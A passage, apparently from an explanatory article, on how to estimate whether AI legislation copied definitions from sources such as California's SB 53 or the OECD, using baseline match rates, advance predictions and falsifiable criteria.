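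For legislation, the baseline could come from AI bills written before the supposed source appeared. Suppose that 2 of 40 bills written before California published SB 53's final definition contain a ten-word match with it, compared with 12 of 40 written afterwards. The match rate rises from 5% to 30%, and this 25-point increase is a rough estimate of the effect of publishing the definition. The estimate would be too high if another common source appeared at the same time, or if drafters started using language models in the meantime.

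Predictions made before a text appears are also valuable, because a researcher who already has both documents can always find some resemblance to emphasise. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the OECD adopted its new definition on 8 November 2023 and that the EU was expected to incorporate it. The EU announced the alignment a month later, and the enacted law contains the 30-word match. This is good evidence of a connection, but not of one-way influence, since the people who made the prediction may have known the two organisations were coordinating.

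A prediction should also specify what would count against it. For example, someone who expects Congress to copy California's definition could count a federal bill as evidence against the prediction if it had a threshold of 100 people and no item on loss of control, as the RAISE Act did when New York's legislature first passed it.
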